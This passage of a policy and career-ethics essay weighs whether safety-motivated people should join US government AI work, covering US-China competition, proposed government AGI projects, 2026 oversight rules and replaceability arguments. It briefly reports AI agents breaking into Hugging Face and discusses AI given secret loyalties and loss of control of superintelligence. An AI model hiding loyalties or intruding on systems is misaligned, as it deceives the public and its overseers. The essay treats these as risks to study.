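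Stretton's wording is loose, because a foundation worried about AI disasters is not the AI industry, although Open Philanthropy did once give OpenAI $30 million. His complaint is stronger if it is about the donor's ideas rather than its profits. Even if Horizon gives its fellows no instructions, a program that recruits people interested in AI risk will bring more of them into government, which is presumably one reason for funding it. Nine fellows had worked for Republicans in Congress and six for Democrats, so at least their hosts were not all from one party.

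The evidence does not show that any fellow changed a law, but it suggests why safety-motivated staff might end up working on China. Export controls are one of the few policies that both they and national security hawks support, so a fellow who works on them will find allies in both parties. A fellow who wants to propose joint safety research with Beijing would have fewer allies during their two years.

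### Managed competition

Sullivan tried to combine the two approaches. In September 2022, three weeks before the chip controls, he said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. In a podcast interview that 80,000 Hours republished after he left office, he argued for "managed competition," in which the United States and China "compete like hell" but keep enough guardrails to avoid conflict. He calls competition a "chronic condition" that no "grand bargain" can cure. He also worries that the Pentagon adopts AI too slowly.

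Some evidence supports his view. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024, and Biden and Xi reached their agreement on nuclear launch that November. Both came after the chip controls, so competition evidently did not rule out a limited agreement.

Competition with China shaped almost everything else. Two Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that "every background conversation" with Biden's senior officials "came back to China". Sullivan is not motivated by AI safety in the sense used here, but he took existential risk seriously enough to make it one of his four categories of AI issues. If someone with his views and access produced one modest agreement and a series of expanding export controls, a junior adviser should probably expect to work on the competition more often than on guardrails.

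### Whether the race is real

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. Almost all the people promoting the strong version of this story are Westerners, he writes, and many of them stand to gain from it through investments or looser regulation. He argues that the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

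Chinese policy documents fit his account fairly well. A Transformer article based largely on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote reports that China's main national AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also has not pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state effort would need. The article criticizes groups that share a funder with Transformer, which makes it a little more credible on the safety movement's role.

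The best reply is that the United States and China would be competing even if nobody called it a race. China announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its companies have copied American models and bought smuggled chips, and several of their chief executives say they are pursuing AGI. The Chinese government's modest language may partly reflect a shortage of chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese labs. If the shortage is part of the reason, export controls may have helped keep China out of a race that supporters of the controls thought it had already joined.

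Julian Gewirtz, Biden's former China director, gives the reply more support. He told 80,000 Hours that the biggest influence on Beijing's thinking about AI risk over the past year or so was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that heightened long-standing fears of American hacking. Beijing was reacting to what an American company had built, and no adviser's reassurances could have changed that.

The way officials talk about AI competition still has some effect. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. In a collection published by the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge, several writers warn that the idea of a race can be self-fulfilling.

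Ó hÉigeartaigh and his critics can both be right, because they are mostly describing different things. Governments do compete over chips, weapons and markets, and that is a good reason to guard American models against theft. It is much less certain that both governments are rushing to build a single decisive AI system. Only that kind of race would give officials much of an excuse, though still a bad one, for skipping safety work.

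### What the two governments were saying in 2026

The American and Chinese governments both sent mixed signals. Trump wrote that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to Rendall and colleagues, and in September he played down calls for a slowdown. In the spring, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the "real threat to AI safety" would be any other nation setting the global standard. Yet around the same time, the two governments were reportedly considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side. As a summit between Trump and Xi approached, Washington tightened rules on electronics-testing laboratories in China, and Beijing protested sharply. Zhang (2026) interprets such moves as both sides "laying down markers" before bargaining.

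Gewirtz thinks China's leaders care most about staying in power, so when Chinese officials warn of losing control, they mean political control as well as control of AI systems. He doubts that anyone can design an ideal treaty. He would start with steps each country has its own reasons to take, such as keeping AI systems under control, and build from there. He also thinks the Chinese government's lack of interest in AGI is changing. The clearest signs of this change would be a move to centralize computing power or to buy more of the Nvidia chips that Beijing has so far rationed. An intelligence analyst could watch for both and report honestly if neither appeared. That would do more to temper the race than speeches about cooperation.

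Engineers could help too. Tom Milton, who runs a British hardware lab, told 80,000 Hours that only about 50 engineers worldwide work on ways to verify how a country is using its AI chips. His company is testing a method that repeats a data center's work on a separate machine, to check that the center is running an agreed model and not training a new one. If the two governments agreed next month to pause the training of new models, he says, neither could trust the other unless both shut down their data centers entirely. Few officials would agree to that, however well an adviser had explained the risks.

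## Taking a post before a government AGI project begins

Some people motivated by AI safety want a government job mainly for the position it might lead to in a few years. They expect the United States to take over the development of AGI, or at least to direct it, once officials see how powerful it could become. Such a project would be secret and rushed, so its leaders would probably fill many important posts with people who already had clearances and officials' trust. An expert who waited for the announcement might arrive after others had decided how to test the models, who could use them and who could stop a training run. They conclude that safety experts should enter early, even if their first jobs are dull.

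### The proposals

In the best-known forecast, the 2024 *Situational Awareness* chapter *IV. The Project*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. The arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, or a joint venture in which the leading AI companies merge more or less voluntarily, so the government would not necessarily own the companies. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

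Aschenbrenner thinks that a private company cannot keep out Chinese spies and that no "random CEO" should command what he expects to be the most powerful weapon in the world. He also fears that competing companies would rush through the most dangerous period, while a single government project could slow down. He considers such a project inevitable, but he is not confident it would be competent. He thinks an early start would help because officials need a couple of years to learn the subject and secure the laboratories.

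His account supports early entry less than it first seems to. In it, the researchers at the secure site would come from AI companies, not from government offices. He also recalls that the government's first uranium committee, formed in 1939, was slow and gave Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research. Lyman Briggs, who chaired that committee, had little say by the time the Army took over the bomb project in 1942. General Groves later ordered a clearance for Oppenheimer over security officers' objections. A government in a hurry can therefore bring in outsiders and pass over its existing officials. Those officials would still matter for vetting staff, writing contracts and deciding who reports to whom, so the case for early entry is probably stronger for policy and security specialists than for machine learning researchers.

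The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, put a Manhattan Project for AGI first among the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). All 12 members approved the report. It proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and a "DX rating" for AI supplies, which would oblige suppliers to fill the project's orders before others. The recommendation does not mention safety or name anyone to take charge. In the Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist objected that the commission was calling for a race on "threadbare evidence". A person motivated by AI safety might share that objection and still want to be in a government post when the project's safety measures and leadership are decided.

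*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, compares a single project with several competing ones. It finds most of the effects hard to predict. A merger would end the race among Western companies but might prompt China to speed up. The merged project's models would be harder to steal, but spies would also try harder to steal them. The clearest effect is that a merger would concentrate power. No rival company would have both the skill and the motive to expose abuses, and a small group could more easily give the AI secret loyalties, so that it served them while appearing to serve the public. Mainly for this reason, Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good.

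Forethought also doubts that a single project is inevitable. Rising costs might leave fewer companies, but if the revenue from AGI were more than double the cost of training it, a second company could still afford to compete. The government could also protect its interests through contracts. But Forethought agrees that if a single project is coming anyway, people should start shaping it sooner. It thinks the difference between a good project and a bad one matters more than whether there is one project or several. It suggests one design in which the central project would only train and test models, while private companies would adapt them and sell access. This is probably the best argument for taking a post early, because someone could work on such limits without believing that the project was a good idea.

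### Why a project might bring disaster

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, for the sake of argument, their opponents' assumptions that superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. China would then have reason to attack an American project before it finished. Secrecy would not solve the problem. China could keep pace using stolen research if its spies got in, and would have more reason to attack if they could not.

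Such a large advantage would also require very fast progress, leaving little time to work out how to control the system. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China. If superintelligence develops slowly, as Rendall and colleagues think possible, countries would have time to adapt, and much of the reason for a crash project would disappear.

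Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather hold back if it believed the other would too. In their illustration, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it should get 2 and the other 0. (Their table swaps these last two numbers, which contradicts their explanation.) If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above one in nine.

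That threshold is encouragingly low, but it depends on the payoffs. A government that valued winning alone at more than 10 would race even if it trusted its rival completely. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers are too great for a well-informed government to value winning that highly. An insider who agreed with them would do better to work on how to verify restraint than to prepare for a project.

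Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also oppose a Manhattan Project for AI, but they expect little from treaties. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt chaired the 2021 commission that had encouraged competition with China. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, points out that satellites could easily see a compound in the desert and that many of its best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. Rivals could bribe or blackmail insiders, secretly sabotage training runs, attack the cooling or power supply, and, as a last resort, fire missiles. Burying the data centers would make construction take three to five times as long.

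They call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and want governments to preserve it. Each side would make clear how it would respond to particular actions, keep its data centers away from cities and let the other see some of what happens inside them. The scheme depends on governments recognizing a bid for dominance in time, which may be difficult because a company training a commercial model uses much the same chips and buildings. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, the posts worth taking early include intelligence jobs for analysts who can tell the two apart, since a false alarm could start a war.

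*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives a different reason to take such a post. It describes an American national project as likely, very dangerous and unlikely to achieve its goals, but suggests that the project's leaders might recognize the danger and switch to building the technology needed to enforce a halt. They would be more likely to switch if someone they trusted could show them evidence of the danger.

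### What existed in December 2026

In a state-run project, the government decides what AI to build, pays for it and controls who may use it. Under state oversight, companies decide what to build, and the government may test their models, delay their release or block it. By these definitions, the United States was overseeing companies in December 2026 and had no public AGI project.

The Genesis Mission comes closest to the Manhattan Project in how it is publicized. The Energy Department leads the mission, which aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). About 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have pledged $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help (Wilkinson 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Wilkinson's earlier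 *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* lists Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the contributors.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year and describes their subject as "Super Intelligence" for science. The projects mostly apply AI to scientific problems. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all kinds of AI, so the term does not mean the projects are building superintelligence.

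The funding is also small compared with the Manhattan Project's. Hendrycks and colleagues put that project's cost at 0.4 percent of American GDP, which today would be more than $100 billion. Wilkinson reports that both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work.

Oversight has developed faster. On June 2, Trump signed an order giving the NSA 60 days to develop secret tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners (MoFo, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). The order's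 text specifies that it does not create mandatory licensing (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*).

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreign use of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which showed that the denial might mean little. Anthropic had to withdraw both models and could not restore them until July 1. Hendrix (2026) discusses the episode in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. OpenAI later limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. In mid-October the administration still had not published the framework that the June order required.

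Critics disagree about what is wrong with the order. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues that it is a good framework for regulation but should have been mandatory. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) objects that it relies on broad executive discretion and tries to avoid accountability in the courts. Heath's worry applies directly to a future AGI project because officials who can stop a company from releasing a model could use the same threat to influence what it builds next. Oversight could then turn into directing the company's work without any announcement.

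On September 29, companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Some of the people checking the strongest models will therefore work for private auditors. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

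The government's civilian testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. CAISI tests models before release for risks such as hacking and biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with major developers, according to DWT (2026). 80,000 Hours estimates CAISI's budget at about $15 million a year and reports that Britain spends about 50 times as much relative to the size of its economy. At $250,000 a person, $15 million would pay for 60 people and leave nothing for computing. One more good tester could matter a lot in such a small office, although the NSA's director makes the final decision on which models are covered.

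Aschenbrenner expected a frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems on its own, to push the US government to start an AGI project. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two months later, the government had an accord and a plan for audits. The date he predicted for the project has not passed, but so far the government has chosen to supervise companies instead.

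### Forecasts and waiting times

If a project begins in 2027 or 2028, most newcomers are probably too late. Even with fairly good luck, someone who applied in January 2027 would get a clearance a year later, and might then need until 2029 or 2030 to earn the trust the argument depends on.

Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said in June 2026 that AGI was "only a few years out now". 80,000 Hours, which quotes him, thinks company leaders are too optimistic but puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50 percent. It also reports that METR, an independent evaluation group, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and found that its AI was improving twice as fast as the year before, largely because AI was doing the work. A project to build AGI would have to start before AGI existed, so a newcomer has less time to take a post than these forecasts suggest.

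Someone who already has a clearance could change posts much sooner. The government can also speed up hiring. According to Linklaters, the June order directed the federal personnel office to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force, a program that brings technologists into government. Trump's national security memorandum that month also called for a reserve of outside experts. If its members can keep their current jobs, a researcher could prepare for a project without giving up much.

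### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much the start date matters. Let one point be a small, fixed reduction in the chance of disaster. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a government AGI project, and holding a relevant post when it begins would improve the outcome by 100 points compared with whoever would otherwise hold the post. The best other job is worth 3 points. A newcomer with a 10 percent chance of holding such a post when the project begins can expect 0.3 × 0.1 × 100 = 3 points, the same as from the other job.

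Only the start date and the chance of holding a post vary in the table. Each result is given after subtracting the 3 points for the other job.

| Project begins | Newcomer's chance of a post | Newcomer's result | Chance for someone already cleared | Their result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | 1% | −2.7 | 20% | +3.0 |
| End of 2028 | 10% | 0 | 25% | +4.5 |
| 2031 | 25% | +4.5 | 30% | +6.0 |

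Nobody knows when a project would begin, so an applicant has to average over the possible dates. A newcomer who thinks mid-2027, the end of 2028 and 2031 are equally likely has a 12 percent chance of a post and comes out 0.6 points ahead. One who gives those dates weights of 50, 30 and 20 percent comes out 0.45 points behind. If the chance of any project is 15 percent instead of 30, the other job is better for both newcomers.

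The calculation undervalues early entry in one respect, because it gives the government job no value unless a project begins. Suppose the newcomer's ordinary work, such as testing models at CAISI, is worth 2 points. Then a newcomer who expects a project at the end of 2028 comes out 2 points ahead by taking the job, and would lose only 1 point if no project ever began. A useful job in oversight is therefore a much better bet than a dull one taken only to be in place when a project begins.

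### Safer, likelier or both

The example also assumes that the people who enter don't affect whether a project begins. A junior tester almost certainly wouldn't, but a respected adviser who kept telling senior officials that AGI was close might, and so might a group of safety experts whose presence made the project look responsible.

Suppose a national project would be 1,000 points worse than leaving AI to several companies under supervision. In the table, someone who already has a security clearance gains 4.5 points if the project begins at the end of 2028. Making the project 0.45 percentage points more likely would cancel that gain. If a national project would be better than the alternative, perhaps because the companies cannot stop China from stealing their models, making it more likely would add to their gain. Forethought is uncertain which is better, which is a good reason not to push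 for a project.

Even purely technical safety work could make a project more likely. Katzke and Futerman imagine a government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds the technology, and a 20 percent chance that China builds it if America holds back. If the government considers these outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. If the chance of losing control were 25 percent, it would hold back. But if safety experts then joined and cut that chance to 15 percent, the government would start the project because they had made it safer.

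Whether the world is safer depends on which risks make up the 20 percent. If a quarter of it is the risk that China loses control of its AI and the rest is the risk that China dominates other countries, the chance of an uncontrolled superintelligence has risen from 5 percent to 15 percent. An official who mainly fears Chinese dominance would still consider that an improvement, but many safety-motivated people would not.

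This favors work that helps whether or not a project begins. Forethought suggests protecting AI models better against theft and finding ways to prevent them from having secret loyalties. An engineer could do either at an AI company or in a government office, without persuading anyone that the United States needs a Manhattan Project. This does not mean that safety experts should leave a project dangerous so that officials will be afraid to start it. Officials might underestimate the danger and start it anyway, and the experts' work would then be badly needed.

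## What difference one person makes if someone else would take the job

A project may badly need safety work but have little need for one particular person, if someone else would do the job just as well. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a young chemist in poor health who cannot find work. His wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such weapons, and the older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George. The job would go to another young chemist, who has no such scruples and would probably push the research harder. The older man admits that he partly wants to keep this rival out.

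People often make the same argument for defense work, saying that the military will build the system anyway, so it is better that someone careful works on it.

### Integrity and the consequentialist reply

Consequentialists, who judge an act by its results, seem bound to tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thought this was the wrong answer, but he objected more to the way consequentialists reach it. If only results matter, George is as responsible for what his rival does after a refusal as for what he does himself. Williams held that people have a special responsibility for their own actions, because these come from the commitments they have built their lives around. If George must drop his opposition to chemical weapons because his rival is keen on them, the rival's plans determine what George does. Williams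 called this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between his convictions and his actions.

Williams did not think integrity settled every case. In another of his examples, soldiers are about to shoot twenty prisoners but will free nineteen if a traveler called Jim shoots one himself. Williams thought Jim should probably do it. An applicant who hopes to prevent an AI disaster may feel closer to Jim than to George but, unlike Jim, has to guess what will happen if they refuse.

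The philosopher Glover (1975) took the consequentialist side in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*. He doubted that people lose their integrity whenever they overrule a moral feeling. Someone may feel revulsion at experiments on animals, think about what medicine gains from them, and decide the revulsion was too strong. He also thought that people who refuse in order to keep their hands clean may leave others to suffer the consequences. He retold Dostoevsky's story of a wicked old woman in a burning lake. Her guardian angel is pulling her out with an onion, her one gift to a beggar. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away because the onion is hers, and it breaks. Glover could admire the character of someone who refuses and still think they were wrong to refuse.

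William MacAskill, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, grants that Williams may be right about George. But in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), he argues that many people have no deep commitment against the career in question, or have one that rests on a mistake. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to support Karl Marx's research. MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than a refusal would have.

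George's predicament therefore fits safety-motivated people who oppose all military work much better than it fits someone who mainly wants to prevent AI disasters and has no objection to armed forces. That person would be acting on their commitment by testing AI at Fort Belvoir. Their work would also differ from George's, because a tester looks for faults, whereas the older chemist wants George to do the harmful research more slowly.

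### Glover on making no difference

Glover distinguished two excuses that people often confuse. One is that a single person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagined a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch when 100 armed bandits arrive, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. A week later the bandits return feeling guilty. Every bowl holds 100 beans, so this time each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody would notice a single missing bean, and each bandit leaves convinced that he has harmed no one, though the villagers have lost their whole lunch again. Glover concluded that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm, even if nobody could perceive that share. By the same reasoning, an engineer who writes a small part of a harmful surveillance system has done a small part of the harm.

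Glover found it harder to answer the other excuse, that someone else would do the same thing. His example was a scientist who wishes his country did no research on chemical weapons but can truthfully say that another scientist will do it if he doesn't. Glover did not want to rely on an absolute ban, so he looked for other effects of taking the job. The scientist might find more useful research elsewhere, while a rival who cares less about usefulness probably would not. Colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons research if he joins. If he refuses on principle, he can criticize the work without looking like a hypocrite, and he may slightly change what other scientists consider acceptable. Glover wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less".

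The scientist could also take the job and work as slowly as he can without losing it. Glover thought such constant deceit would be hard to keep out of the rest of the scientist's life. In defense work, working slowly could also get people killed, since soldiers may depend on the system he works on. The scientist could also go to prison.

These other effects do not always favor refusing. Glover accepted that a scientist with little influence, a large family and no other prospects might do better, on balance, to take the job. An engineer who can choose between several AI companies has a much weaker excuse for taking it.

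### A harm that would happen anyway

MacAskill imagines a graduate, Sophie, who could save ten lives a week as a charity worker. If the next candidate would save nine, Sophie saves only one more by taking the job. MacAskill uses this mainly to argue that she should earn a high salary and give much of it away, since the next candidate for a lucrative job would probably keep the money. He extends the argument to "morally controversial" careers, including some in the arms industry. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, and her replacement would have caused at least as much pollution, she makes nobody worse off and her donations make some people better off. He compares her to Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately ran them less efficiently than someone else would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

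*'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (80,000 Hours, 2015) explains that a person's real impact is smaller than it looks if someone else would have taken the job, but nobody knows how much smaller. Even if replacement halves the impact of someone doing a great deal of harm, the remaining harm is still large. The employer may also be unable to find anyone else at the same salary, or the best candidate may be much better than the next. In the same article, 80,000 Hours apologizes for having sometimes presented a misleadingly simple version of the replaceability argument, including as a partial defense of harmful jobs.

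Other critics think the argument permits too much. Oxford Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good* objects that replaceability alone would permit any job, provided that someone equally qualified would otherwise take it and do more harm. MacAskill excludes "reprehensible" careers such as contract killing, partly because a morally sensitive person could hardly bear them. The post answers that people who do terrible things usually believe they are good. In a comment, Richard Yetter Chappell suggested that replaceability might matter for work that does harm indirectly, but not for work that grossly violates people's rights. The post's author replied with a harsher version of Glover's bandits, in which ten hit men each give the same victim a dose of poison too small to kill on its own.

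The line Chappell draws is useful for defense work even if it is blurry. It would let an applicant count replaceability when deciding whether to test logistics software, but not when deciding whether to help plan a massacre. Politicians sometimes defend selling weapons to oppressive governments by saying that the sale leaves the victims no worse off. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the "inconsequence argument" and argues that it often fails to justify the sale.

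80,000 Hours now advises against jobs that directly cause serious harm, even for people who expect that someone else would take them. Its article *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* lists weapons development among jobs that might be too harmful, though it warns that the list is guesswork. It treats national security as a possible exception, because someone working there might reduce the risks from AI enough to outweigh the harm. As a rough guide, it suggests that benefits 100 times as large as the harms might justify breaking an ordinary moral rule, and that a much smaller ratio might be enough if the harm is a side effect. Few applicants could estimate either the benefits or the harms to within a factor of ten, so the ratio is mostly a reason for caution.

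### Counting the difference

Comparing the applicant with the next candidate leaves out what each of them would do otherwise. The full counterfactual impact of taking a job is

(*A* − *R*) + (*r* − *a*),

where *A* is the value of the applicant's work in the job and *R* is the value of the replacement's. The small letters stand for their work elsewhere: *r* is what the replacement does if the applicant takes the job, and *a* is what the applicant gives up.

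Suppose a tester's work at the Pentagon would be worth 10 points a year and the next candidate's would be worth 8. Whoever doesn't take the job works elsewhere, where the tester could do work worth 3 points at an AI company and the other candidate could do work worth 2. If the tester takes the job, the net gain is (10 − 8) + (2 − 3) = 1 point a year. If the other candidate would do nothing useful elsewhere, there is a net loss of 1 point, and the tester would do more good at the company despite being better at the Pentagon job.

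This comparison is still incomplete, because the job the other candidate takes instead would also have gone to somebody. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference*, calls the comparison with one replacement the "Simple Analysis" and points out that there is really a chain of replacements. The chain might end with one more person working on AI testing, or with someone leaving for another field. An applicant cannot trace the chain, but economists have a way to estimate how it ends.

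### One more worker in a labor market

When one more person offers to work in a field, pay should fall very slightly. Employers then hire a few more people, and some workers go elsewhere. The result depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of supply, *e*ₛ, is the percentage by which the number of willing workers falls when pay falls by 1 percent. The elasticity of demand, *e*_d, is the percentage by which the number of workers employers want rises. One added worker raises employment by

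*e*_d / (*e*ₛ + *e*_d).

Suppose 1,000 engineers write military software, *e*ₛ is 1.5 and *e*_d is 0.5. One more engineer adds 0.1 percent to the supply. Pay has to fall by 0.05 percent before the number of willing engineers matches the number of jobs again. At that pay, employers want 0.025 percent more engineers, which is a quarter of a person. Meanwhile, 0.075 percent of the engineers, or three quarters of a person, leave for other work. The formula gives the same answer, 0.5 / (1.5 + 0.5) = 0.25. This figure is an average, as if the newcomer added a whole engineer one time in four and displaced someone the other three.

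These elasticities are only illustrative. If new engineers need clearances, few people can move in or out of the field quickly, so supply may respond less to pay. If *e*ₛ is 0.5, an added engineer raises employment by 0.5 engineers, twice the earlier estimate.

This weakens MacAskill's claim that Sophie makes nobody worse off, which assumes that she fully displaces someone else. At 0.25, a quarter of the harm would not have happened without her. By the same formula, someone who refuses the job cannot claim to have deprived the military of a whole engineer.

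The calculation works best for contractors and companies, which can adjust pay and staff numbers. A government office may have money for exactly ten testers. If thirty good people apply, it will hire ten whether or not a thirty-first applies, so *e*_d is zero and another applicant doesn't increase employment. The applicant can then make a difference only by doing the job better than the person they displace, or by freeing that person to do something useful.

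If the same office can find only four qualified people at government pay, a fifth fills a post that would otherwise stay empty. Pay does not fall and nobody leaves, so employment rises by one. But posts can also be empty because the office's leaders have stopped hiring, and then even an excellent applicant will not get the job.

### Which defense posts are hard to fill

There is good evidence that the Pentagon lacks AI talent. In its 2021 report, Eric Schmidt's commission called the shortage of skilled people the government's most conspicuous weakness in AI and the greatest obstacle to buying, building and fielding AI for national security. In December 2023 the GAO found that the Pentagon had not defined who belonged to its AI workforce, so it could not properly judge how many more people it needed. Trump's 2026 order to use special hiring and pay powers suggests that ordinary government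 salaries still do not attract enough skilled people.

None of this shows that an applicant for a particular post would be hard to replace. A department can be short of machine learning researchers and have plenty of applicants for general software jobs. It can also create its own shortage, as the Pentagon did when it froze most civilian hiring in early 2025. For someone who wanted one of the empty posts in its Responsible AI Division, finding an official willing to hire them mattered more than having rare skills.

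The strongest claims that candidates are scarce concern tiny specialties, such as checking how a country uses its AI chips. An applicant can learn more about a post by asking how long it has been open and whether its funding is secure. 80,000 Hours suggests asking employers what they would do if they could not hire the applicant. Recruiters have a reason to flatter candidates, so a post that has been empty for a year is better evidence of scarcity than their answer.

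### A testing expert and a software engineer

The tester above has an impact of 1 point if the next candidate would take the job. If the post would otherwise stay empty, the tester adds 10 points and gives up 3, for an impact of 7. If both outcomes are equally likely, the average impact is 4 points. The chance of an empty post therefore matters much more in this example than the 2-point gap in skill between the candidates.

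Now suppose an engineer joins the 1,000 writing military software and works on targeting, where an average engineer's work does 8 points of harm by making unjust strikes easier and 4 points of good by making lawful strikes more accurate. For simplicity, this example ignores what anyone would do in other jobs. Someone who thinks the software does more good than harm can swap the two numbers.

| Who joins the team | Work added, in average engineers | Harm | Good | Net |
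|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average engineer, if nobody would leave | 1 | 8 | 4 | −4 |
| Average engineer, with usual displacement | 0.25 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Engineer who does 50 percent more work | 0.75 | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| Average engineer who adds a useful warning | 0.25 | 2 | 4 | +2 |

If an engineer is easy to replace, the harm and the good they add by taking the job both shrink by the same proportion. An engineer who excuses the harm because someone else would have done it cannot fairly take full credit for the accuracy, since that person would have provided it too.

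The engineer in the last row persuades the team to warn operators when the data behind a target are old, which is worth 3 points. Displacement does not shrink that gain, since no one else would have added the warning. But the engineer needs enough freedom in the job to act differently from a replacement. An engineer who follows the same specifications as everyone else is in the second row, whatever their motives.

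The third row should concern talented people, because skill makes someone harder to replace. In that row, an engineer who does 50 percent more of the ordinary work triples the net harm. Schindler avoided this by running his factories badly, which a defense engineer could not do honestly. The safest jobs for skilled people are therefore those where doing the work well is itself the benefit, which seems truer of testing than of targeting.

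But if a test program turns out to serve a bad purpose, a tester whom nobody could have replaced cannot excuse their part by saying the program would have gone ahead without them.

### When many people decide together

MacAskill's argument works for Sophie partly because most other candidates do not follow it. If all of them planned to give away their salaries, her replacement would too, and she would add little. MacAskill accepts that not everyone should act on his advice. Similarly, if all the finalists for a testing job are safety-motivated and about equally skilled, each can expect to make little difference by taking it.

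The same problem affects refusals. Suppose a military AI program needs 40 engineers and 60 qualified people are willing to join. The program can still fill every post if 20 of them refuse, but if 35 refuse, 15 posts stay empty. Each of those 35 could have reasoned beforehand that one refusal would change nothing. If all 35 had acted on that reasoning, the program would have filled every post. Once 35 have refused, the reasoning no longer holds for any of them, because each could fill an empty post by changing their mind.

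People often answer the excuse that someone else would take the job by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, thought this question was less helpful than it sounds, because it has to describe the choice fully. The full question is what would happen if every scientist took a weapons job whenever an equally good scientist would otherwise take it. The research would go on much as before, as the single scientist had already concluded. The 35 engineers do better only if they can find out, or change, what the others will do.

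Glover described one way this can happen, which he called a spiral. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too. A few engineers who refuse in public might likewise encourage others to refuse, and a respected researcher who joins might encourage others to join. He warned that nobody can easily predict when a spiral will start or how fast it will grow. A successful refusal inside one company also doesn't always stop the work, because the customer can turn to other companies, as the Pentagon did when Palantir and others took over Google's part of Project Maven.

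Safety-motivated people who want to join can coordinate too. Five testers could look for five offices that have no tester instead of competing for one well-known post. They would also have to consider who would fill the jobs they leave. A commenter on the Oxford Uehiro Centre post pointed out that a hit man who loses his job to an altruist will not take the altruist's place at a charity evaluator. Similarly, if the best safety testers all left AI companies for the Pentagon, the people they displaced at the Pentagon would probably not replace them at the companies.

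## Whether safety and security work speeds up military AI

Safety testers who move to the Pentagon could increase the harm that military AI causes even if they do their jobs well, because commanders field a reliable system sooner than an unreliable one and trust it with more tasks. An engineer who stops a drone from mistaking tractors for tanks makes each flight safer, but may also remove the main reason for not using the drone. Coded locks on nuclear weapons could have had a similar effect if they made it easier to keep bombs at allied bases.

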